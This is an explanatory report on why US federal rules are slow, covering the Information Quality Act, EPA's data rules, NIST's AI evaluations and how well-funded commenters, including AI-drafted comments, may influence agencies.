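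Agencies seem less inclined to replace rules with guidance. In an earlier study that the Yackees describe, Raso compared the two at five agencies between 1996 and 2006 and found about one significant guidance document for every twelve rules. He relied on lists from the agencies' own websites, so the true number of guidance documents may be higher.

### White House review, courts, staffing and priority

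Even when a rule is plainly slow, explanation duties are only one possible cause. Of the others, White House review is the easiest to time. According to Yackee and Yackee, review of a proposed rule averaged 44 days under Ronald Reagan and 48 under George H. W. Bush. Legal Planet estimated that formal review accounted for 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in five sample years between 2002 and 2012.

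An earlier and larger study by the Yackees even found that White House review was associated with faster completion for most rules, and with extra delay only for rules that had already taken more than about 21 months. According to The Regulatory Review, the study covered 14,495 federal rules begun between 1988 and 2006 and controlled for differences such as budgets and deadlines. The Yackees suggest that agencies give more attention to rules they must send to the White House. Another possible explanation is that the White House reviews the rules presidents most want, which would finish quickly anyway. And averages are weak evidence about deliberate obstruction. McGarity regards review as the main tool presidents use to slow down particular rules, and the Cato Institute mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years in review.

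*Ossification Revisited* (Jordan 2000) measured the effect of the courts by following the rules that the D.C. Circuit sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Coglianese counts 71 cases in the study, while the Yackees count 61. By the Yackees' account, agencies recovered at least part of what they had wanted in all but five. Often the agency only had to explain the rule better.

This result is evidence against the idea that losing in court usually ends a rule. It does not measure the resources agencies use to prepare for judicial review or the rules they drop for fear of it, and Jordan accepts that review may discourage complex rules. A rule can also recover only if the administration still wants it, which was no longer true of the airline fee rule. Agencies have good reason to prepare for lawsuits, since three quarters of the economically significant EPA rules in Johnson's study ended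 up in court.

The Fish and Wildlife Service allows a closer comparison, because it wrote two groups of rules under the same presidents and much the same law. Between 1974 and 1990, it finished fewer than 60 percent of its Endangered Species Act rules within a year of proposing them, compared with nearly all of its other rules. General changes in the courts or the White House cannot explain that gap. Decisions to protect a species depend on disputed scientific evidence, and some are politically charged. Either the science or answering objections to it took longer, but we can't tell which from publication dates. The same ambiguity applies to delays at other risk regulators, including any that would assess AI.

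Lack of staff can delay a rule that nobody opposes. Bednar (2025) surveyed federal executives who work on rules and argues that agencies often lack the capacity to carry out a president's policies. When the Yackees interviewed Interior officials in 2010, several blamed delays on the department's own lawyers. Drafts sat for months or years in the Solicitor's Office, which some rule writers called a "black hole", because the lawyers put lawsuits first. The effects of staffing and explanation duties are hard to separate here, since lawyers review drafts partly to make sure the explanation will survive in court. More money seems to help, as bigger departmental budgets went with faster rules in the Yackees' larger study.

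OSHA officials blamed slow rulemaking on procedure, shifting priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to the agency's rules. GAO interviewed them and outside experts from both the workers' and the employers' side. Revae Moran, who directed the work, was not persuaded that the law explained everything. According to Morrison, in *A delayed process*, other agencies have to meet some of the same requirements, so GAO thought shifting priorities might be responsible. OSHA had sometimes started a standard and then put it aside for years, as with the scaffold standard, which took 19 years and came out in 1996. Business groups complained instead that OSHA caused its own problems by ignoring employers' concerns.

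The most striking evidence that political priority affects how long rules take comes from the Obama administration. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, it issued 35 major final rules under the Affordable Care Act, on health insurance, and 26 under the Dodd-Frank Act, on financial regulation. Congress had passed both laws in 2010. The Cato Institute infers that agencies can move quickly when an administration wants them to. These 61 rules were subject to the same Administrative Procedure Act and the same courts as other rules, and many affected wealthy industries that could afford to sue.

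The example is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, some of the speed came from putting many of the Affordable Care Act rules into effect as interim final rules, before the administration took comments, so those rules are not evidence that notice and comment is quick. Second, the 61 include only rules that agencies had finished by the end of 2012. Raso describes one that was still unfinished. In 2011, six financial agencies proposed requiring companies that sell securities backed by mortgages and other loans to keep at least 5 percent of the risk. The requirement was a central part of Dodd-Frank, and the same administration wanted it, but in August 2013, three years after the law passed, the agencies published a revised proposal and started taking comments again.

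The evidence fits the view that explanation duties add to the work of making a rule, and that the rule's priority determines whether an agency does that work. A president who badly wants a rule can supply the staff and pressure to finish it within about two years. Without that support, an agency may put the rule aside, as OSHA did with scaffolds, or never start it. If this is right, opponents can hold up a rule by adding enough work that the agency turns to other priorities.

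### What would settle the question

In 2016 Legal Planet sorted the possible causes of delay into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, and found no hard evidence about their relative weight. The later survey of state officials doesn't provide any either. Pierce has called for a study measuring the total time and staff effort behind each of a large number of economically significant rules. That study could not show why important rules are slow, because the rules that attract the heaviest objections also tend to involve the hardest science and face the most determined opponents in Congress.

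A better study would, as the Yackees suggest, sample rules that a statute orders an agency to write and start the clock when the statute takes effect. Researchers could then include rules that agencies abandoned or never began. They would also need to rate each rule's stakes and technical difficulty from the statute alone, before learning what happened to the rule.

They would then need a difference in explanation duties that is unrelated to how hard the rule is. The political scientist Stuart Shapiro looked for one by matching states with different procedures, and The Regulatory Review reports that he found party politics, not procedure, affected the pace of state rules. Federal appeals courts offer another possibility because they assign judges to cases largely by lot. An agency is more likely to lose before three skeptical judges than before three sympathetic ones, even with an equally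 good explanation. If agencies that lost because of the judges they drew then wrote longer explanations, took longer over their next rules or proposed fewer of them, the threat of court review would be the likely cause.

If an agency logged the hours its scientists spent gathering evidence separately from the hours they spent answering comments, researchers could tell whether a rule took ten years because its subject was hard to study or because critics' comments took a long time to answer.

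## How the Information Quality Act and later data rules were used

The Information Quality Act, also called the Data Quality Act, lets people ask an agency to correct information it has published. Its effects are easier to trace than those of most explanation duties because every request and reply is dated. Most other duties operate inside a rulemaking, where their effects are hard to separate from other causes of delay. Early critics predicted that companies would use the Act to stall health and safety rules. Companies did file most of the important requests, but the Act seems to have delayed few rules, largely because courts refused to enforce it.

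### A rider to a spending bill

In December 2000 Congress passed a spending bill of more than 700 pages. Section 515 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, to issue guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies give the public. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines and let "affected persons" seek and obtain corrections. In a Congressional Research Service report, *The Information Quality Act*, Copeland and Simpson (2004) found that Congress held no hearings or debates on the provision and that no committee reported on it.

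Representative Jo Ann Emerson, a Missouri Republican, usually gets credit as the act's sponsor, but the idea came from Jim Tozzi, a lobbyist and former OMB official. Tozzi opened the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness in 1996 because he believed OMB under President Clinton had almost stopped reviewing rules, according to Federal Times (2002). *The Data Quality Act* (Lacko 2004) quotes him as saying that "getting OMB to review regulations was my whole career." Trade associations and companies support the center, which reproduced on its website the Washington Post's statement that Tozzi "wrote the Data Quality Act and arranged for its congressional passage" (Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, *'Data Quality' Law Is Nemesis Of Regulation*, 2004).

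Congress had not discussed the Act, so OMB had to decide what it meant. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the Act the most significant change to rulemaking since the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), while environmental and consumer groups predicted a large number of challenges that would tie up agency scientists.

### How a request for correction works

OMB's final guidelines, issued in February 2002, apply broadly. They define "information" as any communication of facts or data in any form. An agency "disseminates" information when it publishes a risk assessment and, in OMB's view, when it relies on someone else's study in a proposed rule. The guidelines exempt press releases. Agencies may presume that peer-reviewed data are objective, but a challenger can rebut the presumption.

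Information that clearly affects important public policies or private decisions is considered "influential" and has to meet a higher standard. The agency must generally reveal enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to redo the analysis and get similar results. If privacy or trade secrets prevent that, the agency must check its results with special rigor and say what checks it made. Lacko notes that agencies can waive the standards temporarily in an emergency.

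OMB borrowed its rules for risk assessments from the Safe Drinking Water Act. Agencies must adopt or adapt that law's principles, which call for the best available peer-reviewed science. The principles also call for assessments to state, where practicable, a central estimate of the risk, upper and lower bounds, and each significant uncertainty. Critics questioned whether rules written for drinking water suited every other health and safety law.

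For example, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department, a requester writes to identify the information, explain how it affects them, and say which standard it violates. The requester bears the burden of proof, and the division responsible for the information investigates. NIST tries to answer within 60 days and will not take more than 120 unless the requester agrees. A requester who loses has 30 days to appeal to a senior official, who usually decides within 60 days. Nobody involved in the first decision takes part in the appeal, and neither stage includes a hearing.

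If someone asks NIST to correct information in a proposed rule that is open for comment, NIST treats the request as a comment and answers it when it issues the final rule. Other agencies have similar provisions, so during a rulemaking the Act often gives companies little they did not already have.

### Atrazine

The first important test concerned atrazine, a weedkiller that American farmers use mainly on corn. In 2002 EPA was reviewing whether, and on what conditions, farmers could keep using it. The agency's environmental risk assessment, published that April, described experiments by Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at Berkeley. Hayes had reported that very low concentrations of atrazine gave male frogs extra testes, or ovarian tissue inside their testes, and suggested that the chemical stimulated an enzyme that turns testosterone into estrogen. EPA said these changes raised concerns but that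 there was "no conclusive evidence" that they harmed reproduction, and it called for more tests.

On November 25, 2002, Tozzi's center, the Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, a coalition of farmers and agricultural groups, asked EPA to correct the assessment. Tozzi was working with Syngenta, atrazine's largest manufacturer, according to *Data Quality Act Hamstrings Pesticide Regulation* (2004), in which the advocacy group Beyond Pesticides summarized the Washington Post's reporting.

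The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Request for Correction of Information Contained in the Atrazine Environmental Risk Assessment* (2002) argued mainly that the assessment could not cite Hayes's frog results, whether or not his work contained mistakes, because the Act requires reliable information and nobody had yet validated a test for hormonal effects of atrazine. Validation would include showing that different laboratories get consistent results with the test. A federal committee to which EPA belonged had said that agencies must validate new tests before using them to support regulation. The petitioners asked EPA to state instead that there was "no reliable evidence" of hormonal effects in the environment, and that there could be none until validated tests existed.

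EPA had conceded that it had not approved any test of this kind for regulatory use. But Center for Effective Government's *Data Quality's First Test* points out that the argument would have ruled out all studies of hormone-disrupting chemicals, not just Hayes's work on atrazine, however often they were repeated, until EPA finished its test protocols. The zoologist Theo Colborn thought EPA would be lucky to have one crude test within five years.

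EPA answered on January 30, 2003, in a two-page letter. It called the requested statement "inappropriate", defended its use of the studies, and said it would deal with the complaint through the comment process on atrazine. The next day it approved its interim decision on atrazine, which stated that hormone disruption should not be a basis for regulating the chemical at that time and that atrazine should undergo more definitive testing once protocols existed. But EPA also wrote that it lacked the evidence to say that there was no reliable evidence. In its reply to comments, it rejected the petitioners' reading of the Act and said it would consider data from before the protocols existed, as long as the data allowed sound scientific judgments.

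The request did not delay the decision. A court settlement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, required an interim decision in January 2003, and EPA met that deadline.

It is harder to say whether the request weakened the decision. Beyond Pesticides blames the Act for EPA's refusal to regulate atrazine as a hormone disruptor. It also says EPA agreed that it could not regulate any chemical as a hormone disruptor until tests were in place, but EPA's reply to comments does not support this second claim. The Triazine Network had raised the lack of validated tests in ordinary comments before anyone filed a request, so EPA would have had to answer that objection even without the Act.

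In his defense, Tozzi points to a panel of outside scientists that EPA convened later, which found serious flaws in the design or method of all the field studies it reviewed. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Tozzi Response* presents this under a heading that says all studies of atrazine were flawed, but the passage it quotes concerns field studies, and some of Hayes's experiments took place in a laboratory. EPA let farmers continue to use atrazine, and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chemical Industry Pressures EPA to Protect Herbicide, not Wildlife*.

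Tozzi tried again in July 2019 with an "IQA Alert" about a newer ecological risk assessment of atrazine. EPA (2019) declined in December to consider it. The agency's guidelines had no provision for alerts, but it refused mainly because the public already had a way to object. EPA had taken more than 100,000 comments on its draft assessments, including some from Tozzi's center, and was about to publish a proposed decision for another round of comments. It invited the center to file a request after the final decision if it still had concerns. EPA's review of atrazine continued during the five months it took to send the two-page refusal.

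### Who used the Act, and how often

Agencies reported 24,618 correction requests for fiscal year 2003, but 24,433 of them asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency to fix its flood insurance maps. OMB judged that the Act had prompted only about 35 substantive requests. OMB Watch, a public interest group that monitored OMB, counted 98 and said that industry had filed nearly three-quarters of them. OMB had said, without giving numbers, that requests came from all segments of society.

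According to Beyond Pesticides, a Washington Post count found 39 significant petitions in the first 20 months. Companies, trade associations or their lobbyists filed 32, and environmental or citizen groups filed seven. Agencies had granted five, all from industry, denied five and diverted five to other procedures. The other 24 were pending.

These figures are clear evidence of who used the Act but weaker evidence that agencies favored industry, because industry filed so many of the requests. If agencies had picked five of the 39 requests at random, all five would have come from industry about a third of the time.

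Some agencies receive few correction requests under the Act. The National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* lists none for fiscal years 2021 to 2025. Requests no longer come only from companies. In January 2026 White Coat Waste, which campaigns against government animal experiments, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to correct remarks an official had made on the agency director's podcast about research on dogs and cats. On the 120th day, NIH (2026) wrote that it needed more time.

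### The corrections it produced

Defenders can show that the Act has fixed errors. After a chemical company pointed out that the material used in a government toxicity study contained a contaminant, the National Toxicology Program took its summary of the study off its website. The Maritime Administration withdrew a study of inland barge traffic that it could not support. Several environmental groups used the Act to obtain a review behind a proposed Forest Service rule, and the agency then posted the review online. *Government Misinformation* (Bakst 2021), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also lists corrections to federal statements on smokeless tobacco, bicycle helmets and phthalates, a group of plastic additives.

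According to Copeland and Simpson, nearly half of the requests in OMB's first report were about minor matters, including one about wrong names on a photograph of Richard Nixon with Elvis Presley. The contested requests were usually about how to interpret uncertain evidence. OMB said that agencies had denied most of the serious requests because the agencies' interpretations were reasonable, and that requesters might have had more success arguing that an agency had understated its uncertainty.

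The critics want the Act repealed. Sidney Shapiro (2005) told a House subcommittee that agencies already had procedures for checking data, and that companies used the Act to attack policies they disliked. The best example is the campaign by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, against a national assessment of climate change on which 300 experts had commented. The institute filed requests with three agencies and sued when they refused. The requests did not lead to the correction of any figures, but the government settled the suit by adding a notice that nobody had reviewed the assessment under the Act's standards. The institute then told the press that the notice proved the assessment was "propaganda, not science".

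### Why courts do not enforce it

The Act does not mention courts, and in June 2004 a federal district judge ruled that it does not allow judicial review. The Justice Department took the same position in another case. The most important test was *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*. The Chamber of Commerce and the Salt Institute, a trade association, had used the Act to demand the data behind a federally funded study that linked eating less salt to lower blood pressure. NIH refused, and they sued. In 2006 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that they had no standing because the Act gives nobody a legal right to information or to its correctness.

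Bakst lists later cases in which the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit also declined to enforce the Act, and partly blames OMB. The statute lets people "seek and obtain" corrections, but OMB's guidelines added the words "where appropriate", and some judges read those words as letting the agency decide whether to correct anything. Bakst wants Congress to authorize lawsuits and to specify in law which documents need peer review, so that an agency can't avoid the strict standard by putting a document in a lower category. EPA's inspector general concluded in 2011 that the technical document behind the 2009 endangerment finding was a "highly influential scientific assessment", OMB's most demanding category. Ten years later EPA still had not classified it that way.

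Thomas McGarity, quoted in Scientific American's *A Regulation on Regulations*, warned that a request costs nothing to file, and that "if you get judicial review, you can shut down the government." That exaggerates a sound concern. Under the APA, a company can usually sue only over a final decision, such as a rule. If it could also sue over each report and risk assessment leading up to the rule, it could take the agency to court years earlier, before the agency had regulated anything. The 2011 version of the Regulatory Accountability Act would have moved toward allowing such suits.

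### How much delay the Act caused

OMB said in 2004 that it had no evidence that the Act had slowed rulemaking, but it had collected no data and relied on its own impressions. Agencies were slow to answer requests, taking more than five months over eight of those from the first year. In August 2003 the ozone industry objected to EPA's description of bromate as a likely human carcinogen. Bromate can form in drinking water when utilities treat it with ozone. EPA took over eight months to reject the request and about as long to reject the appeal, which closed the matter in June 2005.

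However, the Act does not stop an agency from regulating while a request is pending, and EPA regulated atrazine the day after it replied. The strongest claim of real delay concerns the government's biennial Report on Carcinogens. According to *Lobbying for Cancer*, in the left-wing magazine In These Times, the report ran more than a year late while the Department of Health and Human Services considered ten industry complaints. The magazine does not show that the complaints alone caused the delay, but state regulators and doctors rely on the report's list of dangerous substances, so holding it back could delay protection elsewhere.

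The Act also takes up the time of a few specialists. A toxicologist who spends a month on a trade association's appeal cannot spend that month writing a risk assessment. Nobody knows how much time is lost this way. The Center for Progressive Regulation's *Truth and Science Betrayed* (2005), which argued for repeal, acknowledged that the amount was unclear, and EPA had told the group that it could not report the hours its staff spent on requests.

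The Act therefore caused little delay compared with White House priorities, court review of final rules, or the cost test that stopped EPA from banning asbestos. Its record suggests that a data-quality duty becomes a serious obstacle mainly when someone can enforce it in court.

### EPA's "secret science" rule

The next data rule affected which studies an agency could use. Its supporters called research "secret science" if outsiders couldn't examine the raw data. House Republicans passed bills against using such research, but the bills died in the Senate. In April 2018 EPA proposed a rule that would do much the same. The final rule, issued in January 2021, required the agency to give more weight to studies whose dose-response data were available for others to reanalyze, though the administrator could make exceptions.

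Many scientists support sharing data, but much of the evidence on air pollution comes from medical records that researchers promised to keep private. Harvard's 1993 Six Cities study followed about 8,000 people and found that those in cities with more fine soot died earlier. It supports many of the limits on that pollutant. Other scientists had reanalyzed its data under confidentiality agreements and confirmed the main results, but the public could not download the data. The rule would have counted this against the study, although it did not make the findings less accurate.

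After working on the rule for nearly three years, EPA published it two weeks before President Trump left office and put it into effect at once, calling it an internal procedure. Environmental groups sued in Montana. Judge Brian Morris ruled on January 27 that the rule was substantive, because it determined how EPA would weigh evidence, so the agency could not skip the usual 30-day wait. The "housekeeping" statute EPA had relied on, which lets departments run their own affairs, could not support a substantive rule. EPA, by then under new leadership, asked the judge to vacate the rule, and he did so on February 1, 26 days after it was published.

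### The "gold standard" order

President Trump returned to the subject on May 23, 2025, with an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine qualities of good science, including being reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, and free of conflicts of interest. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy. They should not rely on highly unlikely or "overly precautionary" assumptions unless the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise relevant to the decision. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee to handle alleged violations.

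An executive order needs no notice and comment, so the President avoided the procedure that had taken up most of the first attempt. The order also creates no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to officials the administration has chosen. Scientists who had spent years campaigning for open data objected more to this enforcement arrangement than to the nine qualities, which few of them dispute. A political appointee could call a study defective because of its unwelcome conclusion. The phrase about precaution is a particular problem for regulators of rare disasters, who have to plan for unlikely events.

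Agencies published plans for carrying out the order in August 2025. The repeal of the endangerment finding, which EPA proposed that month, was an early test of how evenly the government would apply the order. EPA had relied on a climate report, and the records of how the government prepared it came out only after environmental groups sued under the advisory committee law. Outsiders could enforce that law's disclosure requirement, but they cannot enforce the order, which had not led the government to release the records.

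### NIST and the testing of AI

The Information Quality Act already covers the federal government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of NIST, which now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It makes no rules, but it tests models for dangerous abilities and security flaws and publishes some of the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company's models lagged behind American ones and had security weaknesses. CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Findings like those about DeepSeek could drive away a developer's customers. NIST defines an affected person as anyone who uses, benefits from or "is harmed by" the information, so under that definition a company that disliked its results could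 ask for a correction.

No company appears to have done so. NIST's page of requests has entries only for 2025, and the request posted there concerns encryption. In that request, *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) complained about one number in a report comparing encryption methods that should withstand quantum computers. Bernstein belonged to the team behind one of the methods and said that NIST had used measurements of old software, which made the method look about four times slower at one task than it was.

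NIST (2025) denied the request after 89 days. It said it had copied the figure correctly from a public source, that results vary between testing platforms, and that a better figure would not have changed its conclusions. It also gave a reason that would apply whether or not the figure was accurate. The report belonged to a series that NIST treats as "fundamental research communication", which the guidelines do not cover.

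If NIST published an AI evaluation in that series, it could give the developer the same answer. NIST also excludes press releases and fact sheets. Because it is not a regulator, it does not expect to publish anything "influential", so the strict rules on reproducing results would not apply. These exclusions let the center publish quickly in a field where a test can be out of date within months and where NIST says the science of measurement needs work. They also leave developers with little recourse when NIST judges them wrongly.

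Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness wants the Act to play a larger part. In a post on AI policy, it promoted a paper by Michael Stumborg of the Center for Naval Analyses, who wants Congress to extend the Act to all federal data and OMB to write binding, quantifiable definitions of terms such as "objectivity". An AI developer could then make the argument the atrazine petitioners made, since few tests of dangerous AI abilities have official protocols. NIST is only now taking comments, until February 2027, on its draft practices for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

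The exclusions would also matter less once another agency used an evaluation to regulate. Under a 2019 OMB memo, information is influential when it is a principal basis for a federal decision. If the Commerce Department restricted a model mainly because of NIST's tests, the developer could argue that the tests had to meet the strict standard, regardless of which series NIST had published them in. If an agency cited the tests in a proposed rule, the APA would also require it to answer objections to them, and the developer could sue under that law.

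## Who supplies the evidence in public comments

An AI developer that disputed a federal agency's evidence would usually gain more from commenting on a proposed rule than from filing a request for correction, because courts enforce the agency's duty to answer comments. Judges developed that duty through hard look review. In 2015 the Supreme Court described the duty as a requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act itself (Levin 2025, *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*). Some scholars argue that this duty gives the most influence to whoever sends the most material.

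### Why longer comments pay

McGarity thought that extra objections help a rule's opponents, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agency has a 99 percent chance of answering each objection adequately. If commenters raise 20 objections, it has an 82 percent chance of answering them all adequately. If they raise 200, the chance falls to 13 percent. Real agencies face better odds because judges overlook some weak answers, but each added objection still makes a loss in court a little more likely.

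Commenters also have a defensive reason to include everything, because people who don't raise a point during the comment period generally can't raise it in court later. Judges limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but the APA doesn't limit the length of comments.

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, named this problem *information capture*, the influence a participant gains by supplying more technical material than a regulator or the other participants can process. Wagner blames "filter failure". Most writers keep a message short because a bored reader can stop reading, but the law requires an agency to consider everything, so participants in a rulemaking have little reason to cut. The letters, calls and petitions wear down the agency's staff. Groups with less money drop out because they can't afford to keep up with the record, and the agency then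 hears mostly from one side.

In Wagner's account, this can happen even if officials want to resist industry and companies don't intend to overwhelm anyone. Some participants do seem to intend it. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which well-funded groups sent massive comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for a later lawsuit, while individuals sent mass comments with little new information. As early as 1978, the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam wrote that a company forced to hand over damaging information should "bury it in a mountain of irrelevant material", according to *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011).

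Levin, who defends the duty to answer comments, accepts that well-funded groups can abuse it but thinks courts have kept it within bounds. Agencies need not answer a point that is obscure, speculative or buried in a long document, which should discourage some padding. Levin adds that comments direct an agency to the issues people care about. The Regulatory Accountability Act of 2011 would instead have made agencies discuss a fixed list of issues in every rulemaking, including ones nobody had raised.

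However, the limits are hard to predict. Two appeals courts recently considered the same comment from a land conservancy on a tax regulation. One held that the Treasury had answered it too briefly, and the other held that it needed no answer. A cautious agency would therefore have answered it at length.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

Wagner and two colleagues tested these ideas on the 90 EPA rules that Pierce had used as evidence that agencies spend years preparing proposals. Each rule, issued between 1994 and 2009, limited toxic emissions from one industry, such as boat builders or coke ovens. The statute ties each limit to what the cleanest 12 percent of existing plants achieve, so EPA needed data held mostly by the companies. Law students went through EPA's index of each rule's file, which lists letters, meetings and calls with outsiders, and counted who had been in touch and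 when.

| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 84 informal contacts per rule, plus 86 that arose from EPA's requests for information | 0.7 contacts per rule |
| Comment period | 35 comments per rule, with some on every rule | 2.4 comments per rule, with none on about half of the rules |
| After the final rule | 9 petitions or lawsuits, plus 7 filed jointly | 4 petitions or lawsuits, plus 7 filed jointly |

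The imbalance was greatest before EPA had published anything, when agencies tend to settle most of a rule. EPA didn't have to record these early contacts, so there may have been more than the records show.

Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and EPA changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Wagner and colleagues classed 83 percent of the changes as weakening the rule. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, which fits the theory that submitting more comments brings more influence.

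Other explanations are possible. A complicated rule is likely to attract more comments and contain more mistakes that need fixing, and a change that relaxes an unworkable limit counts as a weakening. The students could not tell large changes from small ones and often disagreed about how to classify a change. The study also raises the possibility that EPA proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected pressure. Industry submitted an average of 35 comments per rule, which is not many, although the study did not measure their length. The data are better evidence that companies had early access than that they overwhelmed EPA with material.

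Public interest groups did affect when the rules came out. EPA issued 66 of the 90 under court orders that followed lawsuits over missed statutory deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues assume that such groups brought nearly all of those suits. They suggest that the lawsuits may have had a drawback, because a rushed agency depends more on the companies that already have the data. EPA later revised about 70 percent of the rules at least once, usually without taking comments. Only 8 percent of the rules led to an appeals court decision, according to Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*.

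### What commenters cite on AI

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues looked for information capture in federal AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies. A docket is the public file for a proposed rule or a request for information, which an agency uses to ask questions before deciding whether to act. After they removed comments shorter than two pages (most of them from individuals), extra attachments, and near-identical campaign letters, 2,664 comments remained.

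A language model extracted the sources that each comment cited. The researchers then sorted the commenters into six types and the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their statistical model compared how many sources each type of commenter cited, controlling for comment length.

Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and governments just over twice as many. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

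Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their result is evidence against one version of the worry, in which companies overwhelm regulators with references that nobody else can match. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which concerns volume, because the comparison holds length constant. By that measure, a 200-page comment with 100 references is more thinly sourced than a ten-page comment with ten, although the agency would need far longer to answer it. The researchers also left out extra attachments, where a company trying to pack the record could put much of its material. But only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extras were duplicates, so few commenters seem to have tried this.

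Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of technical information. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, and those tests could be what the agency most needs to know about. Trade associations, which the study counts separately from businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did and over three times as many legal sources. Companies may be leaving legal arguments to their trade associations, so the figures for businesses alone may understate what industry supplies. Commenters also had less reason to prepare for a lawsuit when an agency was only requesting information, because there was no rule to challenge.

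The study found that 38 commenters, including companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups, accounted for 55 percent of the citations organizations made to their own work. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38 percent for universities. The business figure rests on only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, but an agency might reasonably ask for the data behind such papers.

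Tran and colleagues could not measure how comments affected regulation, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Their study also does not cover private meetings or the period before a proposal. In the air-toxics rules, most of industry's contact with EPA took place outside the comments. Tran and colleagues note that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

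### What comments change

Agencies discuss many comments that they do not act on. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. It was common for an agency to cite a comment and then turn it down, above all when the commenter had ample money and staff. In Love's view, officials do this to make a rule easier to defend against a lawsuit without giving up control of the policy.

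*When Will They Listen?*, an older study of rules with large economic effects, supports that reading. Agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time. Comments on a rule's legal basis got the most detailed answers but rarely led to policy changes, as one would expect if agencies wrote those answers mainly for judges.

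If Love is right that well-funded commenters often fail to get the text they want, regulatory capture is less of a worry. But the agency still has to answer their comments, so the finding also suggests that much of its work on comments does not change the rule. Some of that work may be worthwhile, since reason-giving is partly meant to produce good reasons for refusing requests.

Rules change a good deal between proposal and final version, whatever the cause. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (March 2026), Leahey compared 954 proposals with the rules that followed, using software to extract each sentence that says what someone must, must not or may do. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations reappeared in recognizable form. Agencies dropped about 13,700, edited about 2,050, and added about 6,700 new ones.

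This seems to conflict with the complaint that agencies settle their rules before proposing them, but the software compares wording, so it counts an obligation as gone if the agency thoroughly rewrote the sentence and kept its meaning. The share of obligations that survived ranged from 57 percent at the Treasury to 19 percent at the Interior Department. Leahey does not identify the causes, and White House review or a new administration can change a rule as much as comments can. Opponents can challenge the added obligations in court by arguing that the public never had a chance to comment on them.

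The APA also lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) examined every such petition to three agencies from 2000 to 2016. Businesses may have filed more often than public interest groups and individuals, but the agencies were largely even-handed. They preferred requests for small updates that eased existing rules, which mostly helped regulated companies, and largely ignored ambitious requests from any side.

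An agency can act quickly on a petition when the administration agrees with it. In one case Walters describes, a group of electric utilities asked EPA in May 2017 to revisit its 2015 rule on storing coal ash. EPA agreed that September and issued a looser rule the following July. On Walters's evidence, an agency would probably set aside a petition for the first binding rule on frontier AI because it would be ambitious. A developer that petitioned to relax a later rule would be seeking the kind of change agencies tend to grant.

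### Comments written by AI

Agencies had trouble with mass comments before language models could write convincing letters. The Center for Progressive Reform says the Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million in its 2017 proceeding on net neutrality, and notes reports that some were filed in the names of people who had not sent them. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2019) explains that the APA doesn't require commenters to identify themselves or require agencies to check who they are. Commenters also don't have to say whether AI wrote the text, so reliable figures on AI-written comments in 2025 and 2026 are scarce.

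A large volume of comments mostly creates clerical work, because an agency can answer a point once, however many people make it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* covers 1,244 letter-writing campaigns to EPA, half of which produced 408 submissions or fewer. It reports that agencies focus on comments with data or analysis, though EPA paid the campaigns some attention.

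AI could cause more trouble by writing comments that raise many different technical objections. Until recently, an opponent had to pay something like a consultant's fee for each objection. A model can draft hundreds for very little money, and the agency would have to check which were sound. A model can also word each sender's letter differently. Tran and colleagues removed campaign letters by looking for comments whose text was more than 90 percent similar, and a test of that kind would not catch letters a model had written separately.

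Agencies could use AI to sort the comments they receive, but they would need to know how much it misses. When Tran and colleagues tested their extraction method against comments marked by hand, it missed 10 to 19 percent of the citations. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and current models would probably do better. Staff would still have to check the sorting for missed objections.

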